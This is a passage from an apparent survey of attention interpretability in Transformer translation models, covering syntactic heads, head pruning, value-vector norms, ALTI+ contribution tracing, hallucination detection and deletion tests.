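Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, tried to recover the structure of whole sentences from attention. They trained models to translate from English into seven languages. They treated each head's weights as the strengths of possible links between words and used a standard algorithm to find the strongest set of links that formed a tree. The weights don't show which word should be at the top of the tree, so the researchers supplied the correct one. They then measured the percentage of words attached to the right parent in 1,000 English sentences.

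The best head, in the English-Chinese model, scored 38.87, compared with 10.1 for trees made from random weights and 88.22 for a supervised parser. English has a strong tendency to branch to the right, and a right-branching tree, which chains neighbouring words together, scored 35.08, so beating random trees doesn't necessarily show much knowledge of syntax. Of the 336 heads in the seven models, only the best one beat the right-branching baseline by more than a point, and one English-Czech head matched it exactly. Raganato and Tiedemann noticed that the higher-scoring trees mostly linked each word to the next.

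These results are consistent with the accuracies for subjects and objects. A head that follows one relation well provides little information about the other words in the sentence, so a tree built from that head alone will still be poor.

Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, trained translation models for all six directions between English, French and German. They combined all 96 encoder heads of each model and looked for phrases rather than links between pairs of words. In about two thirds of the heads, runs of neighbouring words attended to the same position. On a heatmap, these runs look like the vertical bars of a staircase railing. The words in a run often form a phrase, such as a noun with its article.

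To build a tree, Mareček and Rosa keep only the highest weight in each row and treat each run of words as a possible phrase. The average weight in the run becomes the score of that phrase, and scores from different heads add up. They then rescale the scores so that phrases of every length have the same average, since short runs are more common. If $w_{a,b}$ is the resulting weight of the phrase from token $a$ to token $b$, the best tree over those tokens has the score

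$$s_{a,b} = \max_k \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(w_{a,k} + s_{a,k}) + (w_{k+1,b} + s_{k+1,b})\big],$$

where $k$ is the point at which the tree splits in two. The algorithm starts with single tokens and works up to the sentence. It has no training on grammar, so any syntax in the result must come from the attention patterns or from chance similarities between trees.

Mareček and Rosa compared the trees with an automatic parser's output on 1,000 sentences. A phrase counts as correct if it doesn't partly overlap any phrase in the parser's tree. They calculated F1 scores from the share of phrases in each tree that agree with the other tree.

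| Source language | Trees from attention, two target languages | Best balanced-tree baseline | Same method, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.6 and 32.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| German | 42.6 and 43.6 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| French | 41.9 and 44.2 | 31.3 | 25.3 |

The trees from attention beat the baselines, which were balanced trees that split each phrase roughly in half, by 6 to 13 points. Training clearly matters, because the same method gives much worse trees on a model with random parameters. This is better evidence of a match with syntax than the single-head trees provide. The English result is less convincing than the other two because Mareček and Rosa didn't try the simple right-branching tree that had done so well on English before. They do mention that the English reference trees branch strongly to the right.

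The trees also contained plain mistakes, such as one that put *their plants* and *have been damaged* on opposite sides of the highest split. Selecting 18 to 32 of the 96 heads raised F1 by another 3 to 10 points, but the selection depended on the reference parses, and Mareček and Rosa warn that the gain is probably inflated.

### Removing heads

A model could have a head that matches syntax and make no use of it. Voita and colleagues therefore removed heads and measured the quality of the translations. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1, the same for every sentence, and trained the model further with a penalty for open gates:

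$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0).$$

During this stage, each gate is a random variable that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or something in between, and the penalty uses the probability that it is not 0. This replaces a count of the open gates, which would change in jumps and provide no gradient for training. In practice, nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates.

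In the first experiments, they put gates only on the encoder heads and kept the decoder's parameters fixed so that the decoder couldn't learn to compensate for removed heads. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from the English-Russian WMT model lowered its BLEU score by 0.15. Removing 44 from the subtitle model lowered its score by 0.25.

The positional and syntactic heads generally survived longest. When 17 encoder heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. With fewer heads, positional heads also took on the role of following syntactic relations. This suggests that the roles are useful to the model, but also that the surviving heads no longer behave exactly as they did in the original model.

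With gates on all 144 heads, the WMT model kept 26 and its BLEU score fell from 29.6 to 28.9. A new model with the same 26 heads, trained from scratch, scored 28.41. Having many heads therefore seems to help during training, even if most of them are unnecessary afterwards.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a trained English-French Transformer without further training. The model had 16 heads in each layer and 96 in the whole encoder. Its BLEU score was 36.05. They set the output of one encoder head at a time to zero. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and 4 of those improved it. The largest drop was 0.53.

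The other 88 heads may still do useful work. Voita and colleagues found that several heads often follow the same relation, so when one is removed, the others may make up for it. But when Michel and colleagues kept only 20% of the encoder heads, BLEU fell by about 6 points, to around 30. Voita and colleagues removed a similar share of encoder heads and lost 0.15 points. The two studies used different models and languages, and only Voita and colleagues retrained the model. Their result therefore shows what a model can learn to do without, while Michel and colleagues' result shows what a particular trained model relies on.

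Cross-attention was much more sensitive to the removal of heads. Michel and colleagues reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. This made little difference in most layers, and some scores rose slightly, but in the last cross-attention layer it lowered BLEU by 13.56 points, or by 18.89 when they chose the head on one test set and measured the drop on another. Removing more than 60% of the cross-attention heads ruined the translations. Voita and colleagues found that their method removed encoder heads first and kept cross-attention heads longest, which makes sense because the source sentence reaches the decoder only through cross-attention.

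The encoder heads with the clearest syntactic patterns are thus in the part of the model that can lose the most heads. However, BLEU may not measure everything these heads do, since one wrong verb ending in a long sentence has little effect on the score.

### Fixed patterns instead of learned ones

If the model needs encoder heads to find syntactic relations, it should do badly when those heads can't respond to the words. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained models in which seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer had fixed attention weights and only the eighth could learn where to attend. Of the fixed heads, one each attended to the current, previous and next token. Two covered the words further to the left and right, with more weight on nearer ones. At the sixth word, for example, the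 head covering words to the left gave the first four words weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64. The remaining two spread their weight over the whole sentence, one with more weight towards the start and the other with more towards the end.

With 2.9 million training sentences and six decoder layers, fixing the attention patterns of seven heads hardly affected the scores. English-German fell from 25.02 to 24.63 BLEU and German-English from 30.99 to 30.61, and neither difference was statistically significant. Fixing the eighth head as well, so that it always attended to the last token, gave scores of 24.64 and 30.56. With only 133,000 training sentences, fixing seven heads raised the Vietnamese-English score from 26.15 to 29.16, presumably because the model had too little data to learn such simple patterns reliably.

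You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, went further by fixing self-attention in the decoder too. Each head used bell-shaped weights centred on the current token or a neighbour, with 0.40 at the centre, 0.24 on either side and 0.054 one step further out. In a second version they also fixed cross-attention, using the average ratio of sentence lengths to estimate which source position matched each target position. A third version had fixed self-attention and a single learned cross-attention head, in the last decoder layer. These are some of their BLEU scores.

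| Translation direction | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | Self- and cross-attention fixed | Self-attention fixed, one learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German, small data | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| Japanese-English | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| English-Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English-French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

These scores depend heavily on learned cross-attention but only a little on learned self-attention patterns. The model still needs some kind of self-attention, since the English-Romanian score was 27.0 without any. Michel and colleagues saw performance collapse when a model trained with many cross-attention heads was left with one in its last layer, but the last column shows that a model trained with one from the start loses only 1 to 4 points.

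A Transformer with fixed attention patterns can reach a good BLEU score without heads that follow syntax. An ordinary Transformer may still use such heads, because a model trained under a restriction can find another solution. The restricted model still learns its value vectors and the networks between its attention layers, and information can travel further with every layer.

### A high score for attending to *the*

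In translation, comparing heads with a parser tests whether they follow a grammatical relation, but other "syntactic" scores may measure something simpler. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, studied a Transformer with 32 encoder heads and 32 cross-attention heads that summarizes news articles. To find "syntactic" heads, they compared how often each part of speech, such as noun or verb, occurred in an article with how much attention each head gave it. A head scored higher the more these two distributions differed.

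A head can score highly on this measure by favouring one kind of word, whether or not it follows any relation between words. The distance between the distributions is a KL divergence. For a head that puts all its weight on one part of speech, this equals the logarithm of 1 divided by that part of speech's share of the text. If determiners, such as *the* and *a*, make up 10% of the tokens and nouns 30%, a head that attended only to determiners would score $\log 10$, or about 2.3. A head that attended only to nouns, because it was correctly finding subjects and objects, would score about 1.2.

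In one of their models, Baan and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax, a function that can set weights to exactly 0, to try to make the heads easier to interpret. The heads did get higher scores. The researchers then used the gate method from translation to remove 43 of the 64 heads, with almost no effect on ROUGE, a measure of how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. Ten encoder heads remained. Five of them were strongly positional, and the one with the highest syntactic score attended almost exclusively to the word *the*.

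That head had a high "syntactic" score, yet it is hard to see what grammatical information it could provide. It survived pruning, which suggests that it did something useful. Attending to *the* might, for instance, have let it contribute almost nothing most of the time, but we can't tell from the experiment.

In the ordinary softmax model, Baan and colleagues found a cross-attention head that focused on locations, which seems sensible for a news summariser. Removing it made no significant difference to ROUGE, and a second model with the same design but different initial parameters never developed such a head. Pruning eliminated the location head but kept the positional heads.

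### Is syntax the reason?

The pruning evidence is consistent with the idea that a translation model needs certain heads because they supply syntactic information. But syntactic heads also tend to have concentrated weights, and Voita and colleagues found that a head's importance was largely correlated with how concentrated its weights were. A head might therefore survive pruning because it passes on a clear signal from one useful word, even if the grammatical relation between the words is incidental.

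In *Promoting the Knowledge of Source Syntax in Transformer NMT Is Not Needed*, Pham, Macháček and Bojar (2019) trained one attention head to reproduce the dependency tree of the source sentence, and the translations improved. They got an identical gain when they replaced the dependency trees with "linear trees", which only follow the order of the words. The benefit may therefore have come from making the attention patterns more regular rather than from the grammar.

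Raganato and colleagues also measured grammatical errors separately from overall translation quality. They gave their English-German models pairs of translations, one correct and one in which the verb disagreed with its subject, and recorded how often each model assigned a higher probability to the correct one. With six decoder layers, they detected no difference in accuracy between the model with eight learned heads per encoder layer and the model with seven fixed heads and one learned head, even when subject and verb were far apart. Switching off the learned head also made no difference. With a single decoder layer, switching it off lowered accuracy, but so did switching off a fixed head that attended to nearby words.

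The learned head had a clearer effect on word meaning. In a similar test on ambiguous German words, the six-layer model with seven fixed heads chose the right English translation 83.4% of the time with its learned head and 81.6% without it. So this head contributed something that fixed positions couldn't, though the test only showed that it helped the model choose between senses.

You and colleagues did find that learned attention handled long-distance agreement better than their fixed patterns. But their decoder's self-attention was also fixed, and each head could reach only a few words in either direction. The models in the other experiment had heads that covered the whole sentence and a decoder that could learn its own patterns, which may be why their agreement didn't get worse. Together, the results suggest that learned attention can help with syntax, but that the encoder's syntactic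 heads are only one of several ways a translation model can get grammar right.

One can test what a head contributes by changing where it attends, without removing it. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, proposed making the location head attend only to people and checking whether places in the summary turned into people. A similar test for a subject head would make it attend to the wrong noun and check whether the verb changed to agree with that noun.

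## How much information an attended word passes on

A head can attend strongly to a word and still take very little from it, because each position contributes its weight times its value vector, and value vectors differ in length. Suppose a decoder head gives a weight of 0.8 to the end-of-sentence token, whose value vector has length 0.05, and a weight of 0.2 to a content word, whose value vector has length 2. The end-of-sentence token contributes a vector of length $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$, and the word contributes one of length $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. The word's contribution is ten times as long, even though a heatmap of the weights would make the end-of-sentence token look four times as important.

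Cases like this are common in trained translation models. They account for much of the attention on full stops and end-of-sentence tokens, which looks like error when compared with human word alignments.

### Weights and value lengths together

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the two factors together. Each head multiplies its weighted sum by its own part of the layer's output matrix $W^O$. Because both steps are linear, one can apply the matrix to each value vector first and add up the results afterwards:

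$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O .$$

Their norm-based measure of what position $j$ contributes is the length $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. For a whole layer, they add up the heads' vectors for position $j$ before taking the length. Opposite vectors from two heads therefore cancel out, which an average of attention weights can't show.

They first applied the measure to BERT, an encoder-only language model that predicts missing words. BERT gives a lot of attention to a special token that separates two passages, yet earlier researchers had found that changing this attention hardly affected BERT's predictions. The norm-based measure suggests that this is because the separator contributed little whether its weight was large or small. Its transformed vector $f(x)$ tended to be shorter where its weight was larger (a rank correlation of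 −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although a word's frequency was hardly related to its attention weight. A common word therefore tends to contribute less than a rare word with the same weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a German-English Transformer from five random starting points and compared its cross-attention with human word alignments. Choosing source words by contribution instead of weight lowered the best layer's alignment error rate from 47.7% to 41.4% at the output step and from 29.8% to 25.0% at the input step. They attribute the improvement mainly to tokens such as the end-of-sentence token, which had heavy weights but short vectors. Each figure is for a single translator, whereas Chen and colleagues merged the links from two.

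The second layer had the largest average contributions and also gave the best links at the input step, so one could have identified it without human alignments. At the output step, its error rate was 83.0%. Kobayashi and colleagues leave this contrast for future work, but Chen and colleagues found that early layers align the decoder's input rather than its output, which may explain it.

### Attending to a nearly empty token

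Ferrando and Costa-jussà investigated why a decoder puts so much weight on a token that contributes almost nothing. They trained German-English Transformers with six layers of four heads on 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, and compared the attention maps with human word alignments for 508 sentence pairs. They sorted the alignment errors into categories.

Three of the categories involve the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop:

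- Function words and content words link to one of these two tokens.
- Words with no direct translation in the source link to them.
- The last tokens of a word that the model has split, such as the end of *Burtone*, link to them.

These three categories make up 60.6% of the errors in the best layer at the output step and 38.7% at the input step. In the other errors, a function word links to the next content word, or a word links to some other wrong position.

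These links carry so little information because one of the two tokens has value vectors of almost zero length. This happened in all five training runs, though it was the end-of-sentence token in the first four and the full stop in the fifth.

Such a token is useful because softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head must always attend to something. In the example at the start of this section, a decoder that put all its weight on the word would receive a vector of length 2. With 0.8 of the weight on the end-of-sentence token, it receives a vector of length 0.44 at most. The residual connection adds this vector to the decoder's own state, so the shorter the vector is, the more the target prefix dominates the result. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that the decoder attends to the nearly empty token when it relies on the prefix and uses little from the source.

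They support this with a measure of how much each sequence affects a prediction. They add a little random noise to the input vectors of the source tokens, with a standard deviation of 1% of each vector's length, and leave the prefix alone. Over $N$ noisy copies $\hat{x}^n$ of the source, the source contribution is the variance of the predicted word's probability:

$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat{x}^n) - \bar{P}\Big)^2 ,$$

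where $\bar{P}$ is the average probability. Adding noise to the prefix instead gives the prefix contribution. In their example sentence, *and* and *gentlemen* had a large prefix contribution, heavy attention on the final tokens, and a short vector coming out of cross-attention.

Over the whole test set, they counted how often each part of speech gave more than half its attention to the final tokens. Adpositions such as *of* and *by* did so 49.1% of the time, particles 33.9%, nouns 24%, verbs 12.4% and numbers 6.8%. This mostly fits their account, since an English speaker can often guess the next preposition from the words before it but can't guess a number. It would also fit the finding that function words often stay the same when experimenters alter the attention. However, determiners and auxiliary verbs, which are also function words, gave more than half their attention to the final tokens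 only 9.4% and 4.5% of the time.

The attention that isn't on the final tokens still tends to point to the right word. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored those tokens and took the highest remaining weight, the error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3% at the output step and from 29.8% to 23.5% at the input step. Kobayashi and colleagues got a slightly smaller improvement from using vector lengths.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes how a few uninformative tokens receive a disproportionate share of attention in various kinds of Transformer, which makes the weights harder to interpret.

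### Do the weights "largely explain" predictions?

Ferrando and Costa-jussà's results support the claim that when a decoder layer puts most of its weight on a nearly empty token, that layer adds little source information at that step. The title of their paper makes a broader claim, that attention weights fail to align words but "largely explain model predictions".

Even this conclusion requires more than the weights. A person looking at a heatmap has to know which token passes on almost no information, and assuming it was the end-of-sentence token would have been wrong for the fifth training run. The weights also don't show which words in the prefix led to the prediction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used gradients to find that *gentlemen* depended on *ladies*.

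A prediction can depend on the source as well as the prefix even when one cross-attention layer produces a short vector. By the fifth decoder layer, the decoder's state already contains source information from the four layers below. A model could get the source information it needs in the early layers and attend to an uninformative token in later ones.

The evidence is also correlational. Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the final tokens when they read off the alignments, but they didn't change the attention inside the model to see whether the source then had more influence. Their part-of-speech figures cover the whole test set but show only where the attention went. It is reasonable to assume that adpositions depend on the prefix more than numbers do, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't measure this for each part of speech. All the results come from one language pair.

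### Following contributions through the layers

Estimating how much each input token contributes to a prediction requires following information through the whole model. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this called ALTI+. The method first splits each attention layer's output into a sum of vectors, one for every position the layer draws on and one for the decoder's own state. Layer normalisation rescales this sum, but for a given input it is a linear operation plus a constant, so ALTI+ can apply the linear operation to each vector separately.

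Let $\tilde{y}$ be the layer's output and $T_j$ the part that comes from source $j$. ALTI+ measures how close each part is to the whole:

$$c_j = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert \tilde{y}\rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{y} - T_j\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert \tilde{y}\rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{y} - T_k\rVert_1\big)} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the output has a size of 10, and its parts all point in the same direction, with sizes of 0 for the end-of-sentence token, 3 for a source word and 7 for the decoder's state. Their distances from the output are 10, 7 and 3, so the three contributions are 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Unlike a measure of length alone, this takes direction into account: a long vector that points away from the output counts as 0.

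ALTI+ then combines the layers. It treats each contribution as the strength of a connection, multiplies the strengths along every path from an input token to the final state, and adds up the products. In the example, the source contributes 0.3 directly and the decoder's state contributes 0.7. If 0.4 of that state came from the source in the layer below, the source's total contribution would be $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$, compared with 0.3 in the upper layer alone. The prefix would contribute the remaining 0.42.

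The method also follows the paths through the encoder, where tokens mix with their context. In a six-layer German-English model, the token at a given position contributed an average of 41% of the encoder's final vector there, and other tokens contributed the rest. In a multilingual model with 12 encoder layers, the token's own share was just over 47%.

Before being traced through the layers, the contributions in the fifth decoder layer gave an alignment error rate of 38.8% at the output step. This is better than the 41.4% from vector lengths but almost the same as the 39.3% that Ferrando and Costa-jussà got by ignoring the final tokens. Most of the gain in alignment over raw attention therefore seems to come from discounting one or two nearly empty positions. ALTI+ mainly adds the tracing and the split between source and prefix.

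Ferrando and colleagues also found that, in almost every layer, attention to the end-of-sentence token correlated strongly with the contribution of the decoder's own state to the output of cross-attention. They take this as proof that the model uses the token to skip the source. But some correlation is almost inevitable, because if the token's value vector is close to zero, any weight it receives reduces the contribution of the other source positions and raises the state's share of the output. The correlation confirms that the model receives less information from the source when it attends to this token, but it doesn't show that the prediction needed less.

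ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward networks between the attention layers, which process each position's vector separately. It also stops at the decoder's last state, before the model turns that state into probabilities, so it can't show why the model produced one word rather than another.

### Dividing a fixed total

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, had already divided predictions between source and prefix using layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that served to rank attention heads in the pruning experiments. As the method works back from the output, some of the relevance at every decoder layer passes to the encoder and some stays in the decoder. The total remains constant, so at each step $t$

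$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1 .$$

Voita and colleagues count only positive contributions so that the shares behave like proportions. If three neurons add 3, 1 and −2 to a sum, they receive 3/4, 1/4 and 0 of its relevance. A rule that kept the signs would give them 1.5, 0.5 and −1. They chose the positive rule because a version that also used negative contributions produced heatmaps that didn't look reasonable to them. Choosing a rule for its plausibility doesn't establish that the resulting shares are faithful.

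In English-French Transformers, the source's share fell steadily as the translation grew longer, and fell sharply when the model generated the end-of-sentence token. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, relied more on the source. These results are averages over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length.

When the decoder received a prefix from an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped at every position, even after a prefix of a single token. This may be because models normally train on correct prefixes and don't learn to recover from bad ones. In line with this, the drop was smaller for a model trained with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations the model itself generated.

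In the English-French model, the source's end-of-sentence token contributed far more to the translation than other source tokens, which seems to conflict with the findings about nearly empty tokens. Voita and colleagues suggest that the token might help the model track the sentence's tone or the distance to its end.

The two findings may be compatible. When Voita and colleagues compared source positions, they divided each token's relevance by the source's total relevance at that step. A token with most of that relevance could score high even at a step where the source hardly mattered. Relevance also passes through the encoder and the computation of the attention weights, so the end-of-sentence token could matter by affecting other words' vectors, or by drawing attention away from those words, even if its own value vector was almost empty. But they didn't report the lengths of value vectors,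 so it isn't clear whether their model had such a token.

### Translations detached from their source

A translation model sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces fluent text that has little or nothing to do with the source. For example, one German sentence describes moving into hotel rooms, opening the windows and admiring the view, but a model translated it as *The staff were very friendly and helpful.* If attention or contribution scores show how much a model uses its source, they should differ between hallucinations and other translations.

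Two groups tested this on the same collection of 3,415 German-English translations by one six-layer Transformer. People had labelled about 300 of them as hallucinations. Some of these were fully detached from the source, some were strongly but not fully detached, and some, called "oscillatory", repeated words or phrases. The collection's creators used ten detection methods to pick suspicious cases out of 1.8 million translations, so it isn't a random sample and may lack hallucinations that none of these methods could find.

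*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) used only the raw cross-attention of the last layer. It averaged this attention over the heads and over all the steps of a translation, which gives each source token's share of the total attention. Optimal transport measures how much of this attention would have to move to match a reference distribution.

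The simplest reference is uniform attention, with an equal share for each of the $n$ source tokens. The distance is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big|\pi_j - \frac{1}{n}\Big| ,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of token $j$. If one of five tokens received 0.9 of the attention and the others 0.025 each, the distance would be 0.7. A high value means that the decoder attended to a few tokens throughout the translation.

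Their other reference is a set of good translations by the same model. They took the 250,000 held-out translations with the highest automatic quality scores, kept those of similar length to the one under test, and averaged the distances to the four nearest. This version also accounts for how far the attention would have to move along the sentence. A combined detector checks the distance from uniform attention first and uses the good translations if that distance isn't extreme.

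Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, instead used ALTI+ to compute the total source contribution to each output token. They averaged this contribution over the translation and treated a low average as a warning sign of hallucination.

Guerreiro and colleagues compared all these detectors. The figures below are AUROC scores, which give the percentage of times a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation from the rest of the collection. Guessing would score 50.

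| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, distance from uniform | 80.4 | 96.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Attention, distance from good translations | 84.2 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 |
| Attention, combined | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 84.3 | 98.2 | 73.8 | 71.4 |
| Probability the model gave its translation | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
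| Separate model comparing the two sentences' meaning | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

Fully detached hallucinations are easy to detect. With a threshold that catches 90% of them, the combined attention detector wrongly flags 3.6% of the other translations, and ALTI+ flags 2.2%. But the model's probability does nearly as well, at 4.6%, without using attention. For hallucinations of all kinds, the false alarm rate rises to 47.6% for the combined attention detector and 66.3% for ALTI+.

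Dale and colleagues also measured each detector's precision, the percentage of flagged translations that were hallucinations, when it caught 90% of the hallucinations. For fully detached hallucinations, source contribution had a precision of 67.4%, compared with 31.0% for the model's probability. For all hallucinations, the figures were only 12.5% and 13.9%. Flagging translations at random would have been almost as precise, since hallucinations made up about 9.5% of the collection.

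Dale and colleagues suggest that the averaging is responsible. If a translation is half right, the tokens that depend on the source raise the average and hide the ones that don't. The attention detector has a similar problem because it also averages over the whole translation.

Attention detects oscillatory hallucinations much better than source contribution does, but part of its success depends little on where the decoder attends. A translation that repeats itself is often too long for its source, and comparing it with good translations of the same length reveals this because those usually come from longer sources. Without the length filter, this version's AUROC over all hallucinations fell from 84.2 to 80.7.

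Source contribution also helps in choosing replacements for bad translations. Dale and colleagues produced several alternatives for each of 200 sentences, 55% of which had hallucinated translations, and kept the alternative with the highest source contribution. According to three human annotators, this cut the rate of hallucinations to between a third and two fifths of the original. A separate model trained to judge translation quality removed hallucinations about as well and left fewer errors of other kinds.

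In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) likewise built a hallucination detector from the relative contributions of tokens. They identified the signs of hallucination it uses by altering source sentences until a model hallucinated. On English-Chinese and German-English translations, the detector outperformed classifiers based on quality estimation or large pretrained models.

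The choice of decoder layer affects how well attention detects hallucinations. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) returns to the German-English collection and examines all six decoder layers. In fully detached hallucinations, the same source position tended to receive the most attention at every step, whereas in correct translations the attention moved around the sentence.

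One study tried to detect hallucinated translations by measuring how concentrated the attention was at each step and averaging the results. For fully detached hallucinations, this gave an AUROC above 0.93 in the second to fifth layers, but only 0.750 in the last. For strongly detached and oscillatory hallucinations, the last layer's AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that the measure usually ranked correct translations as more likely to be hallucinated than the actual hallucinations.

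Guerreiro and colleagues had used the same last layer and reached 96.4 out of 100 for fully detached hallucinations, probably because they averaged the attention over the steps before measuring its concentration. In the last layer, a correct translation also has concentrated attention at each step, but on a different word each time, so its average is spread out. If a hallucination's attention stays on one token, its average is still concentrated. The two papers also measure distance differently, which may explain some of the gap.

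Some serious errors occur even when the attention looks normal. Guerreiro and colleagues found that their detector missed "translations" that just copied the German sentence. The attention map for such a copy is mostly diagonal, like that of a good translation. Measuring source contribution probably wouldn't catch these cases either, since copying a sentence requires a lot of information from it.

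The same difficulty arises more often with summaries. Onyshchuk and colleagues tested whether attention-based detection could identify summaries of news articles that were unfaithful to the original. The method's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 57.2% on one dataset and 57.6% on another, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained to check facts reached 69.9% and 74.3%. Onyshchuk and colleagues argue that a summariser can attend to the right words in an article and still misstate what they say.

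## Whether attention picks out the words that affect the output

Measures such as ALTI+ estimate how much information each input word passes to the decoder, but the output may not depend on that information. A direct test is to remove the word and see whether the output gets worse. Researchers have used this idea to compare attention with other ways of ranking input words.

### The deletion test

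A deletion test starts with a score for every element of the input, such as its attention weight. The experimenter removes the elements with the highest scores, runs the model again and measures the damage. If $Q$ is the quality of the output, for example its BLEU score, then removing the top $k$ elements of an input $x$ does the damage

$$D(k) = Q(x) - Q(x_{-k}),$$

where $x_{-k}$ is the input without them. A method that finds the elements the model depends on should give a large $D(k)$ even when $k$ is small.

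Suppose a translation model scores 24 BLEU. Removing three words from every sentence lowers the score to 14 if one method picks the words, to 16 if another does, and to 19 if they are picked at random. The first method is the best of the three at finding words that affect the output. The 5-point drop from random removal is the effect of losing any three words.

Removing words makes a sentence unlike the training data, which weakens the test. The model may translate the sentence badly because it is unfamiliar rather than because the model needed the missing words. Comparing several ways of removing words helps to separate these explanations.

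### Attention against gradients

*Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2019) applied deletion tests to attention and to integrated gradients, a kind of saliency. Most of the experiments used a Chinese-English Transformer trained on 20.6 million sentence pairs.

When a model is almost certain of its output, the ordinary gradient for a word can be close to zero, even if that word is the reason for the certainty. Integrated gradients get around this by starting with vectors of zeros, moving them in small steps to their real values, and adding up the gradients along the way. The score of source word $m$ for output word $n$ is

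$$\mathrm{IG}_{m}^{n} = (x_m - x'_m)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_n\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_m}\, da ,$$

where $F_n$ is the probability of the output word, $x$ holds the real word vectors, $x'$ holds the zeros, and $a$ runs from 0 to 1. He and colleagues approximated the integral with 300 steps.

They needed one score per source word for the whole sentence, so they added up each source word's scores over all the output words. For attention, they used the last decoder layer and scored each source word by the highest weight it received at any step, which worked better than adding up the weights.

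They then deleted the top-ranked words, replaced their vectors with zeros ("masking"), or swapped each one for another word of the same part of speech, which keeps the sentence grammatical but makes it nonsensical.

With all three ways of removing words, BLEU fell most when the words were chosen by integrated gradients, about 1 point less when they were chosen by attention, and least when they were chosen at random. With five words removed, integrated gradients lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than random choice did. Choosing content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) or choosing words by their frequency lowered BLEU barely more than random choice did.

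Attention is therefore somewhat useful for ranking words by importance, but gradients are better. The masking test favours integrated gradients, because they estimate the effect of moving a word's vector to zero, which is exactly what masking does. But they also did better when He and colleagues deleted or swapped the words, so the choice of test can't fully explain their advantage.

The order was the same in a recurrent Chinese-English model, where masking the five words that integrated gradients ranked highest cut BLEU by 64%, compared with 55% in the Transformer. It was also the same in Transformers for five other translation directions between English and Chinese, French or Japanese. Comparisons on text classifiers had already found that attention and gradients often disagree.

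A heatmap shows separate attention weights for each output word, but He and colleagues combined these into one ranking of input words per sentence, so their results concern whole sentences. They ranked each input word by its highest weight, which may produce many near-ties because most words that the model translates will receive heavy attention at some step. They also tested only the last decoder layer, although the layers of a Transformer can attend to quite different words.

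Another way to rank words is to mask each one separately and measure how much BLEU falls. This method was the best at finding a single important word, but integrated gradients did better at finding two or more. If either of two words provides enough information on its own, masking one at a time makes both look unimportant. Masking also requires a reference translation to calculate BLEU, while attention and gradients don't.

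### Words the translation leaves out

If attention shows which words affect the output, words that the model fails to translate should receive little attention. He et al. asked annotators to mark such words in 500 Chinese sentences that their Transformer had translated, and the annotators found 553 in 178 of the sentences. The researchers then flagged the source words with the lowest scores and compared them with the annotators' choices. The figures below are F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

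| Share of words flagged | Attention | Masking one word at a time | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.058 | 0.154 | 0.248 |
| 10% | 0.077 | 0.170 | 0.316 |
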